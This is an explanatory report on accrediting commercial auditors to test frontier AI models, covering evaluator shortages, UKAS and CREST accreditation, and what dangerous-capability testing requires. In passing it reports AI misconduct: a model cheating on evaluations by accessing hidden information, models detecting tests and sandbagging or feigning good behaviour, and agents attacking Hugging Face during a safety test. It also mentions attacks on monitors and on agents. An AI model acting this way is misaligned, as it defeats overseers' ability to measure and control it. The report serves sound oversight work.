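# Accrediting commercial auditors to test frontier AI models

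## What is being proposed, and why are testers scarce?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do much of the testing for dangerous abilities themselves, such as whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. Outside checks come from a handful of specialist organisations, many of them nonprofits, and from government institutes in the United States and Britain.

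One proposed remedy is to bring in commercial firms, such as the certification companies, consultancies and accounting firms that already check factories, lifts, company accounts and computer systems. An official or professional body would vet firms that want to test AI models, and a developer could hire any firm it approved. The supply of tests would then no longer depend on how fast a few nonprofits and institutes can recruit.

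The United States has tried something like this on a small scale. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), selected Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, as its first outside evaluator. The two would design tests together, and Scale AI would run them for any developer that volunteered. Scale AI argued in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, slowly and at great cost, and would probably still fall short of demand. Scale AI had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the subjects it listed, mathematics, reasoning and coding, have little to do with weapons.

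Later calls go further. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he also wanted a government agency with the power to block a model, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. Somebody would have to decide which testers are qualified.

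### Testing a model and auditing a company

Two rather different jobs go under the name of AI auditing, and a firm can be good at one and useless at the other.

The first is model testing, which means running experiments on a model to find out what it can do or tends to do. A dangerous-capability test is a model test of whether a model can carry out harms such as cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons, or give serious help to someone who is trying to. For example, EquiStamp, a small commercial evaluator, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark (a standard set of test problems), as its chief executive Chris Canal told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). In the harder version, the model must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Canal said such flaws sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and that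 the Russian and North Korean governments are among the rival bidders.

Model testing also covers behaviour, meaning what a model tends to do when it has the chance. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on hard evaluations by accessing hidden information, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

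The second job is the process audit, which checks whether a company's procedures, records and controls meet a standard or match its own promises. If a developer has promised to test every new model for biological risk before release, for example, an auditor would ask for the dated test records, find out who signed them off, and compare the dates with the release date. Accounting and certification firms routinely do this kind of work in other industries.

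A process audit can find no problems even when the testing is bad. The auditor may confirm that every promised test took place on time without noticing that the test was too easy to reveal anything. Noticing that takes someone who could have run the test. The tests are also still immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results mean much outside the exact settings of the test. Models have also begun to recognise when they are being evaluated, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, so a tester has to guess how a model that knows it is being observed would act elsewhere.

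In practice the two jobs overlap. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision), and had found several new weaknesses. This work examined a company's internal control, as a process audit does, but did so by experiment.

### One firm, four kinds of approval

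"Approve" can mean at least four things, illustrated here with an imaginary firm called Larkfield. Larkfield has 300 employees, makes its money by certifying factories' management systems, and now wants to test frontier models.

Larkfield begins with **registration**, which is entry on an official list. It fills in a form naming its owners and perhaps its main clients, and then appears on a government website. The listing shows that the firm exists and whatever the form required it to disclose, but nobody has checked whether Larkfield employs anyone who can test a model.

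Next comes **certification**, a statement by a third party that a product, management system or person meets a standard. Larkfield hires a certifier, which examines how it protects confidential information and confirms that its system meets a recognised security standard. A developer can take some comfort from that before handing over secrets. It has learnt nothing about whether Larkfield's tests are any good. (Larkfield also issues certificates of its own, to factories now and perhaps to AI developers later, which is one reason people mix up certification and accreditation.)

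**Accreditation** addresses the question that the first two leave open. It is a formal finding by an authoritative body that a testing, inspection or certification organisation is competent for a stated kind of work. Assessors read Larkfield's methods, question its staff and watch them run a test. They may also set a proficiency test, in which Larkfield examines a sample whose correct result the organiser already knows. If Larkfield passes, it receives a scope of accreditation, which lists exactly which tests or audits the body has found it competent to do. If the scope covers tests of whether a model can exploit known software flaws, the developer has some evidence that Larkfield can do that work, but none that it can test for dangers involving biological weapons, which are outside the scope. The word "accredited" on Larkfield's letterhead doesn't show which subjects are covered. The strength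 of the evidence also depends on how well the assessors understand the work they are judging.

**Licensing** is government permission to do a kind of work, which the government can withdraw. Where the law reserves AI verification for licensed firms, Larkfield needs a licence however skilled it is. How much the licence shows about its skill depends on the conditions for getting one. A government might require accreditation first, set its own examination, or ask only for insurance and a clean record. Because Larkfield could lose the licence, it has a reason to behave well that it wouldn't get from a register entry, which may require only a fee.

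Larkfield could obtain all four and still write a poor report on a particular model, because each is a finding about Larkfield rather than about the report. These distinctions already matter in practice because California has enacted both a framework for government-approved assessors and a separate registry of AI auditors, and a bill in Congress would create approved assessors nationally.

### Who does the testing now

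METR is the best known of the specialist evaluators, organisations that mainly test advanced AI models. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022. In October 2026 CNBC reported, citing METR's website, that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff; Business Standard, citing an earlier Business Insider report, gives about 35. Apollo Research, Transluce and Redwood Research do related work, and SecureBio, another nonprofit, concentrates on biological risks. Commercial specialists include EquiStamp and Goodfire, whose researchers study what happens inside a model as it runs.

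On the government side, the testers are CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI at first thought the flaws were harmless, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to produce an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI was writing about its own partners, but the finding reflects badly on its product. The testers had to know both conventional hacking and AI agents well enough to combine the two.

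METR's funding has grown quickly. Its *Updates* page reported on 14 August 2026 that the organisation had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Less than two years earlier, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) had announced about $17 million, its share of a grant for work on dangerous-capability evaluations. CNBC found total contributions of $13.6 million for 2024 in METR's tax filing. The $71 million and the $13.6 million are not directly comparable, since donors may pay out a commitment over several years, but the increase is clear. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies.

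Vals AI, a for-profit startup, has grown from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, in the CNBC article. These figures show that investors will pay for AI evaluation, but they are weaker evidence of capacity to test for dangerous capabilities. Vals AI builds benchmarks of how well models do industry-specific tasks, and a firm can grow on that work without hiring anyone who can assess biological-weapons risk.

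### Why money has not ended the shortage

Before METR announced the $71 million, Barnes told Business Insider that the organization was short of talent rather than money, according to Business Standard. It was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 and still struggling to hire enough researchers.

Each assessment also takes a lot of skilled time. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its main effort from March to June 2026 went into a single report on the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When OpenAI wanted an outside account of how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, two employees and a contractor did METR's part of the work. Kevin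 Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now", and the small number of people working on such an important inquiry supports his view.

Testers are short of time and model access as well as staff. They told Axios that they sometimes get days with a new model where they used to get weeks. Several testers often share one connection with a usage cap, which they reach before they can test thoroughly. Larger tests also cost more because they need more computing power. Chan attributed most of these problems to the fact that developers give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

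If Chan is right, approving more firms will not help much by itself. Ten accredited testers who share one capped connection for three days may learn little more than two would. Approval adds real capacity where it brings access, either because a law requires developers to admit approved firms or because developers trust those firms enough to do so voluntarily. Developers have some reason to be selective. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and, in a later incident, had probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but anyone who holds a frontier developer's secrets is a target, including a firm that has just started testing.

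### Where the demand comes from

Developers produce models faster than outsiders can study them. The Indian Express, drawing on METR's investigation, lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. METR's list of 2026 updates, up to early November, has summaries of two pre-release evaluations, one of an OpenAI model and one of an Anthropic model. This comparison is rough because METR also publishes some work elsewhere.

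Many evaluators also think that testing just before release is too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a safety test, when the public had no access to them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concluded from this that a model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal testing. Checks at those earlier stages would require more and longer visits by people with access to the company's internal systems.

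Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to having such evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in full. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same.

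Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. METR has the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Anthropic has also brought in Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator.

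OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and partly trained versions of models. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI's own wording supports this argument, since it offers access according to "what each evaluation needs", which is narrower than the access an employee has.

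Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, but when they looked for credible outside testers, both ended up with METR. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the six people it has at Anthropic make up more than a tenth of the organisation, and it also has two separate assessments to run at OpenAI. Gyges thinks the arrangement is unsound, partly because METR is too small to check a company of Anthropic's size and partly because METR and Anthropic are too close. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. A large audit firm might be less close to the developer, since its staff are less likely to share a social circle with AI researchers, though it would want the developer's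 fees.

The broadest source of demand for testers is the one-page White House accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each will monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each will then partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to check this too, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports. The accord is voluntary. As the National Law Review pointed out, it has no penalties or supervising agency, and it sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or duty to publish.

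Under the accord, the outsider's task is to check whether controls operate as intended, which is closer to a process audit than to a dangerous-capability test. An experienced evaluator would probably take this to include experiments, since it is hard to know whether a monitor catches a misbehaving model without making one misbehave. An accounting firm could take it to mean reviewing documents and conducting interviews. Either approach would satisfy the text. The accord therefore creates a market with six large clients, each of which decides what to buy and from whom.

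The rules may tighten. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will become law, and a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed assessors, told CNBC that he expects an influx of capital into the field. That would give firms that have never tested a frontier model good commercial reasons to say that they can.

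### What the extra testers might cost

Anthropic says an outside evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that the expertise must include noticing when an evaluation has failed, for instance because the model is only pretending to be well behaved. Although this list comes from a developer, it is demanding, and few organisations could meet it today. Accreditation can cover expertise and perhaps independence, but access and freedom to publish depend on what the developer agrees to or what the law compels.

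The argument for letting commercial firms test models is that waiting also carries risks. Developers are finishing new models every few months, some of the worst behaviour of 2026 happened before any release, and the specialists cannot hire fast enough even at half a million dollars per person. A competent firm that tests a model for one class of risk next year may be more useful than an ideal evaluator who never tests it.

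The opposing worry is that the word "tested" could come to mean less. When METR reports on a model today, readers can assume weeks of work by people who do research on the subject. If a firm hoping for next year's contract can also call a model "tested" after two days with a checklist, a minister or a customer will have no easy way to tell the two reports apart. Freedman, who wants more assessors, fears that without government oversight they would "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep the developers' business. A weak test that a model passes could even leave people worse off than no test, because they would stop looking for problems.

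## How does accreditation of a testing body work?

When a water company wants to know how much lead is in its supply, it sends samples to a laboratory, which follows a written method for measuring lead and a standard for how laboratories should work. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory does both properly. In Britain this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which the government has appointed as the only national accreditation body. UKAS also checks inspectors and certifiers, and calls all these organisations "conformity-assessment bodies".

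### The chain of trust

Accreditation bodies such as UKAS also have to be checked. The standard for them is ISO/IEC 17011, which, like the other numbered standards in this field, comes from two international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC. According to IEC (2017), it sets requirements for accreditation bodies' competence, consistent operation and impartiality. No world authority enforces it, so accreditation bodies assess one another. ANSI's *Overview of ISO/IEC 17011* describes how ANAB, an American accreditation body, uses these peer assessments to show that it meets the standard.

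An accreditation body that passes an evaluation can join a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) built one mainly for laboratories and inspectors, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) built one for certifiers. IAF/ILAC (2025) contains their joint procedures for evaluating accreditation bodies. Mutual recognition gives a customer in Chicago grounds to trust a Manchester laboratory's measurement of lead without repeating it. Governments can still add their own conditions. California, for instance, has provided for state-approved AI assessors, and EU countries formally name the "notified bodies" that may assess certain products.

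Peer evaluators can confirm that UKAS has a sound procedure for choosing qualified assessors, but they may not know who is qualified to judge a test of a frontier model. Few people are qualified to do this, and most of them probably already work for developers or specialist evaluators.

### From application to suspension

If Larkfield, the imaginary firm that certifies factories, applied to UKAS for accreditation as a laboratory that tests AI models, UKAS would follow the process in its *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021).

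**Application and scope.** Larkfield pays a fee and sends in its technical documents, a description of its management system and a list of the tests it wants to offer. UKAS can consider an application for a kind of testing it has never accredited, but it may have to set up a development project first, which adds cost and delay. UKAS then estimates the days of work needed and picks a team. A lead assessor, normally a UKAS employee, examines how Larkfield runs itself, and technical assessors judge the testing. Together they must be competent to cover the entire scope. Larkfield can object to a team member within ten working days, for example because that person works for a rival, but UKAS can overrule the objection.

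**Document review.** The assessors read Larkfield's procedures, training records, internal audits, criteria for staff competence and evidence that its methods are valid. Larkfield can ask for an informal trial visit beforehand to find out where it falls short. UKAS will point out the gaps but won't advise on how to fill them, because it would then be judging its own advice.

UKAS calls witnessing work the most important part of assessing a laboratory. Assessors inspect the equipment, check how the laboratory calculates the uncertainty of its results, and watch staff carry out tests. They prefer to see real work, but will accept a demonstration.

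New entrants to frontier testing could have trouble getting accredited. If a law or a developer gives only accredited firms access to unreleased models, Larkfield cannot show the assessors the work it wants accreditation for. UKAS can use other techniques to assess the firm first, then watch the real work at the first opportunity after granting accreditation. Larkfield could, for example, demonstrate its methods on a public model, but UKAS would not witness it testing an unreleased model until after it was accredited.

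**Findings and decision.** If Larkfield fails to meet a requirement, it has up to three months to identify the cause, fix the problem and send evidence. A UKAS employee who took no part in the assessment then decides whether to grant accreditation, and may approve only some of the tests. UKAS publishes a precise description of the approved scope on its website so that customers know what they are buying.

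A narrowly defined scope is awkward for AI tests, which can go out of date within months. UKAS asks firms to apply to extend their scope at least three months before they need the assessment. Some firms can instead get a "flexible scope", which lets them add or modify activities without applying each time. With a flexible scope, Larkfield could keep up with new models, but customers would be relying more on its judgement and less on the assessors'.

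Accreditation lasts four years. UKAS typically makes a surveillance visit after six months and then every year, with a fuller reassessment before the accreditation expires. Each visit may cover only a sample of the work, but every technical activity must be assessed at least once in the four years. This is probably often enough for a laboratory that measures lead in water, but one that tests AI models might replace a test several times before an assessor watches it. UKAS can visit more often where it sees a higher risk, sometimes without warning. Larkfield must also report significant staff changes, such as the loss of two people from a cyber team of four.

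If Larkfield stops meeting the requirements, UKAS can suspend or withdraw all or part of its accreditation. A suspension shouldn't normally last more than three months. Larkfield must tell its customers and stop describing the affected work as accredited, and UKAS may make it recall reports already issued. Larkfield can still sell the same tests without accreditation, unless the law or its customers require accreditation.

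### What a proficiency test adds

An assessor can watch a laboratory at work to see whether it follows a sensible procedure, and a proficiency test checks whether it gets the right answer. The test's organiser prepares a batch of near-identical samples, perhaps water with a known amount of lead, and sends one to each of many laboratories. The laboratories measure their samples in the usual way and report their results to the organiser without conferring.

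The organiser often scores each result with the formula z = (x − X) ÷ σ, where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value, and σ is the spread the organiser considers reasonable for competent laboratories. Suppose the accepted value is 10 micrograms of lead per litre, σ is 0.5, and a laboratory reports 11.2. Its score is (11.2 − 10) ÷ 0.5, or 2.4. By the usual convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score below −3 or above 3 is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is a warning. This laboratory gets a warning and should find out why its result was high. UKAS assessors look at these scores when they judge a testing laboratory.

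All this depends on having an accepted value. The organiser can add a measured amount of lead to water, but nobody knows in advance exactly what a frontier model can do, though an organiser could use a model with a planted fault. Organisers in other fields sometimes use the participants' consensus as the accepted value, but this would be risky for AI. If every tester used the same weak method, they would all underestimate the model by about the same amount and all receive excellent scores.

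### Which standard would a frontier tester have to meet?

The answer depends on what the tester claims to do. Four standards, or combinations of standards, are plausible candidates.

| Standard | Who it is for | What assessors check | What accreditation would show about AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratories | Valid methods, suitable equipment, sound estimates of uncertainty, staff who can do the test, proficiency-test results | The firm can run the named tests on a model |
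| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Whether inspectors are competent, follow the full procedure on site and keep proper records | The firm can examine a system and judge it against stated requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | How the certifier evaluates products and decides whether they pass | The firm can decide whether an AI product meets a stated set of requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 with 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Whether auditors are competent and audits are sound and impartial | The firm can judge how a company manages its AI |

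The laboratory standard is the closest match for dangerous-capability tests because it requires the closest scrutiny of the test itself. The inspection standard might suit reviews of a developer's safeguards, which depend heavily on the reviewer's professional judgement. UKAS considers on-site observation particularly important when an inspection relies on such judgement, and its assessors watch for inspectors who take shortcuts.

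Product certification would need an agreed list of requirements that a safe frontier model must meet, and no such list exists yet. If there were one, the certifier could rely on another organisation's laboratory to run the tests, provided that the laboratory met the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025.

The fourth row involves three standards that are easy to confuse. ISO/IEC 42001 is for companies that make or use AI, and covers their AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures they use to control their AI. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for firms that certify management systems of any kind. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, adds requirements for firms that certify companies against 42001. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that specific criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff are needed because this certification market is new.

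According to IEC (2025), 42006 covers the certification of organisations that provide, develop or use AI systems, so a recruitment agency that uses AI to sort applications could seek the same certificate as a company that trains frontier models. An auditor with plenty of experience auditing recruitment agencies may never have seen a dangerous-capability test.

### Why certifying AI management is not evidence of skill in testing

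Suppose Larkfield gives up on the laboratory for now and becomes an accredited certifier of AI management systems, which is much closer to its existing business. Its first client is a frontier developer whose records show that a new model solved 12% of a set of hacking tasks.

If the developer followed a sound procedure for the test, it may well deserve its certificate. But the records in a process audit won't show whether 12% is a good estimate of what the model can do. Perhaps the developer's staff gave the model poor tools, and it would have solved 50% with better ones.

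Before accrediting a management-system certifier, UKAS watches at least one "stage one" audit, which mainly examines documents and readiness, and one "stage two" audit, which checks whether the system works in practice. The assessors would see how well Larkfield's staff interview people and follow up on records. They would have no reason to ask anyone to get a model to attack a computer, so they wouldn't discover whether Larkfield could run a better test.

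UKAS's rules separate these kinds of competence. UKAS issues a separate certificate and scope for each standard a firm meets. It even gives laboratories separate certificates for testing and for calibration (checking the accuracy of measuring instruments), although both come under ISO/IEC 17025. If UKAS doesn't treat skill in calibration as proof of skill in testing, it would be strange for a developer to treat skill in auditing management systems as proof of skill in testing frontier models.

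Certifiers have some useful habits, such as keeping clients' secrets and recording evidence carefully. A large certification company may also own good laboratories, and in that case the laboratory's accreditation is the relevant evidence. Buyers will need to read the scope closely, because a single certificate may cover both kinds of work. ISO notes that 42006 can form part of wider schemes under ISO/IEC 17065 for certifying AI products.

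### A draft scope for testing cyberattack ability

If Larkfield did go ahead with a laboratory, it would have to write a scope entry like the invented one in the table, which covers one test of whether a model can break into computer systems. The last column marks where an assessor would have no agreed reference to judge the entry against.

| Item | Draft entry | Is there an agreed reference today? |
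|---|---|---|
| Model tested | A stated version of the model, with stated tools, safeguards and computing budget | **No.** Testers choose their own settings |
| Method | 100 tasks. In each, the model must find and exploit a software flaw known to the laboratory. A program confirms each success | **No** |
| Result | Percentage of tasks solved | **No.** Developers set their own danger thresholds |
| Repeatability | Two runs with the same settings differ by no more than 6 percentage points in 95% of cases | **Partly.** The statistics are standard, but there is no agreed limit |
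| Uncertainty | About 9 percentage points either way, for chance and the choice of tasks | **Partly.** There is no agreed way to estimate how far a test understates ability |
| Staff competence | One experienced penetration tester and one person skilled at getting models to perform at their best | **Partly.** Qualifications exist for the penetration tester only |
| Containment | A closed network whose only outside connection is to the model, with a person watching who can stop the test | **Partly.** Security standards cover networks and data, but not an AI agent that tries to get out |

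The repeatability figure comes from a hypothetical model that always solves 20 of the 100 tasks, never solves 60, and solves the remaining 20 half the time. Its average score is 30%. Only those last 20 tasks vary from run to run, so the standard deviation of the score is √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 100, or about 2.2 percentage points. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times as large, or about 3.2 points, and 95% of differences fall within roughly twice that.

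The uncertainty is larger because customers want to know how the model performs on software flaws in general, and Larkfield has tested it on only 100. If those 100 are a random sample, the standard error of a 30% score from one run is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 points. This gives a 95% range of roughly 21% to 39%. Averaging many runs would narrow the range only to about 22% to 38%, because every run would use the same 100 tasks. A very repeatable test can therefore still give an imprecise estimate of how the model would perform on other flaws.

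Neither figure covers what is probably the largest source of error. The model may have had poor tools, or it may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. In either case its true ability could be far above 39%. (Errors can also go the other way, for instance if the model saw the tasks during training.) Unlike the amount of lead in a water sample, which is the same whatever the chemist's skill, a model's score depends heavily on how well the tester draws out its abilities. This is why the second person in the staffing entry matters so much, and why the lack of a recognised qualification for that person is a serious gap.

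Containment matters because the model under test is trying to break into computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety test, so an assessor would have good reason to ask Larkfield to show that its barriers work. The connection to the model needs particular care because Larkfield would usually reach an unreleased model through the developer's systems, so it could not simply disconnect from the network.

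An international standard proposed by Singapore may narrow some of these gaps. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, a network of law firms, ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8 covers benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) for generative AI, and aims to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. "AWI" means that ISO had approved the work but was still at an early stage of it. Even once finished, a standard for generative AI as a whole might leave laboratories to decide which hacking tasks are good evidence of danger.

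A missing reference wouldn't necessarily stop UKAS from accrediting Larkfield. The laboratory standard allows firms to develop their own methods if they can show the methods are valid, and assessors check how they have shown it. But customers should read the accreditation more cautiously in that case. It would show that Larkfield runs its chosen test competently and consistently, but the assessors would have had little outside evidence on whether it had chosen the right test.

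### CREST's accreditation for firms that test AI

In August 2026, CREST, a not-for-profit cybersecurity industry body founded in 2006, opened an accreditation scheme for testing AI systems. CREST judges firms against standards it writes itself, whereas a national body such as UKAS applies the international standards.

CREST launched two easily confused AI schemes within a month. Both concern penetration testing, in which a firm tries to break into a client's computer systems with permission. The July scheme, AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, covers firms that use AI as a tool for this work. The August scheme, Security Testing of AI, covers firms that test AI systems themselves. Simpson (2026) drew the same distinction when announcing the July scheme on CREST's website, and said the second accreditation would follow.

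Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reported in September that ten companies had gained accreditation, all under the July scheme. CREST had therefore confirmed that they use AI responsibly, but this isn't evidence that they can test an AI system.

For the August scheme, CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, staff competence, methods and tools, and quality controls, as well as how it identifies AI-specific risks and what evidence supports its conclusions (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). Firms must already have CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. Companies that aren't CREST members can also apply (Compare the Cloud, *Testing the testers*).

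Individual testers don't need a CREST qualification. CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* says that CREST judges people on their skills, experience and any qualifications they hold. This seems sensible in a field too new to have many recognised qualifications, but it relies more on the judgement of CREST's assessors. Another CREST accreditation, for searching computer systems for known weaknesses, includes a technical assessment of the firm's capability. Neither Tarre nor Compare the Cloud mentions a practical test like this for the AI scheme.

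Abacus (2026), an IT company that obtained the underlying accreditation, said that CREST assessed its penetration testing between October 2025 and February 2026. The company had to provide client references and evidence of staff training, quality control and how it handles client data, and it must renew the accreditation every year. This account comes from one firm's press release, and other firms' assessments may be quicker or slower. A firm that starts with neither accreditation should probably allow several months.

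CREST can also act against firms that fall short. Its chief executive, Nick Benson, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* that the July accreditation is tied to CREST's existing complaints and disciplinary processes.

The August scheme covers both a model and the system around it. According to Tarre, that includes applications, instructions to the model, data sources, memory, plugins and any other systems that the AI's output affects. This is a good way to find out whether a company can safely use an AI system.

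Security testers check whether an AI system can be attacked, while dangerous-capability testers check whether a model could carry out an attack or help someone else do so. If a bank uses a chatbot to answer customers, a security tester tries to trick the chatbot into revealing someone's account details, for instance by hiding instructions in a document that the chatbot will read. A dangerous-capability tester wants to know whether the model behind the chatbot could help a criminal break into the bank's network, or do it alone. Protecting the chatbot well wouldn't make the underlying model any worse at hacking.

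Penetration testers have some of the skills needed to test AI models. A good one knows how real attackers exploit software, and could help Larkfield design the 100 tasks in its draft scope and check whether the model had really solved them. Larkfield would still need someone who could get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model, and a safe place to run it. For tests involving biological weapons, it would need entirely different experts, and CREST accreditation wouldn't help it find them.

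## Can consulting and certification firms test for dangerous capabilities?

Suppose a developer asks Larkfield, the imaginary certification firm, whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. Larkfield has plenty of auditors but no biologists. It could plan the job, protect the developer's secrets and write a clear report, but it couldn't yet run the test, which needs a combination of skills that few organisations have.

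### What the test demands

Testing starts with a threat model, an account of who might do the harm, what steps they would have to take, and which of those steps the AI could make easier. Only someone from the field can write a good one. A virologist, for example, knows which laboratory steps beginners usually fail at. A test that covers only the steps anyone can look up may make a model seem dangerous when it helps no more than a web search would.

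The experts then turn the difficult steps into tasks. Each task must be safe to run and hard enough to distinguish a dangerous model from one that only has broad knowledge. It also can't be on the internet, because a model may have been trained on anything online.

Next, the testers try to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They give it suitable tools, vary the instructions and let it try again. Retries alone can reverse a result. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A tester who ran the task once would probably report a failure, even though a criminal who could try up to 20 times would probably succeed. Testers may also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal hides what the model can do.

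A model's test score means little without a human baseline, which is the result that people of known skill get on the same tasks. Someone has to find those people, pay them and make sure they try hard.

Someone also has to read the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did. A scoring program can count 70 failures out of 100, but a reader may discover that a broken tool caused 15 of them, or that the model got some of its successes by finding the answers. There can be a lot to read. METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Software can search that much material, but the investigator still has to know what would be suspicious.

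In biology tests, the questions, the correct answers and the model's replies might all help an attacker, so the tester needs to store them securely and let only a few people see them.

Finally, testers need access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can question the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to different answers. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect the whole system and fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples).

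Testers with deeper access can learn more in a given time. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly, a black-box tester, who sees only whether each answer is right or wrong, would have to ask the question about 80 times to estimate that chance to within 10 percentage points. A grey-box tester may be able to read the probability directly, at least when the answers are short.

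Charnock and colleagues also count information and time as parts of access. Evaluators need to know what the developer's own tests found and how its safeguards work. The time allowed before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with little information might be enough for a minor update, and that white-box access with comprehensive information suits a model whose abilities have increased sharply. They expect testers with deeper access to miss fewer dangers.

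That benefit depends on whether the auditor has the skills to use the access. Larkfield would gain little from permission to fine-tune a model if none of its staff knew how.

### Who did what in one biology test

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and its academic partners published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. As Epoch AI explains, the test's questions ask how to fix problems in complex virology experiments, and often include images. Many rely on tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up in the laboratory and rarely write down.

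Dozens of virologists contributed to the 322 questions. Virologists also supplied the baseline by answering questions in their own sub-areas with internet access, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 43.8%. That is about twice the experts' average, though it would look like a failing score without the baseline.

The test is evidence about whether o3 can explain why an experiment failed, which is one skill an attacker might lack. It doesn't show that o3 could have guided a beginner to a working weapon, because an untrained person would also have to carry out the experiment. Judging how much the result matters requires a threat model.

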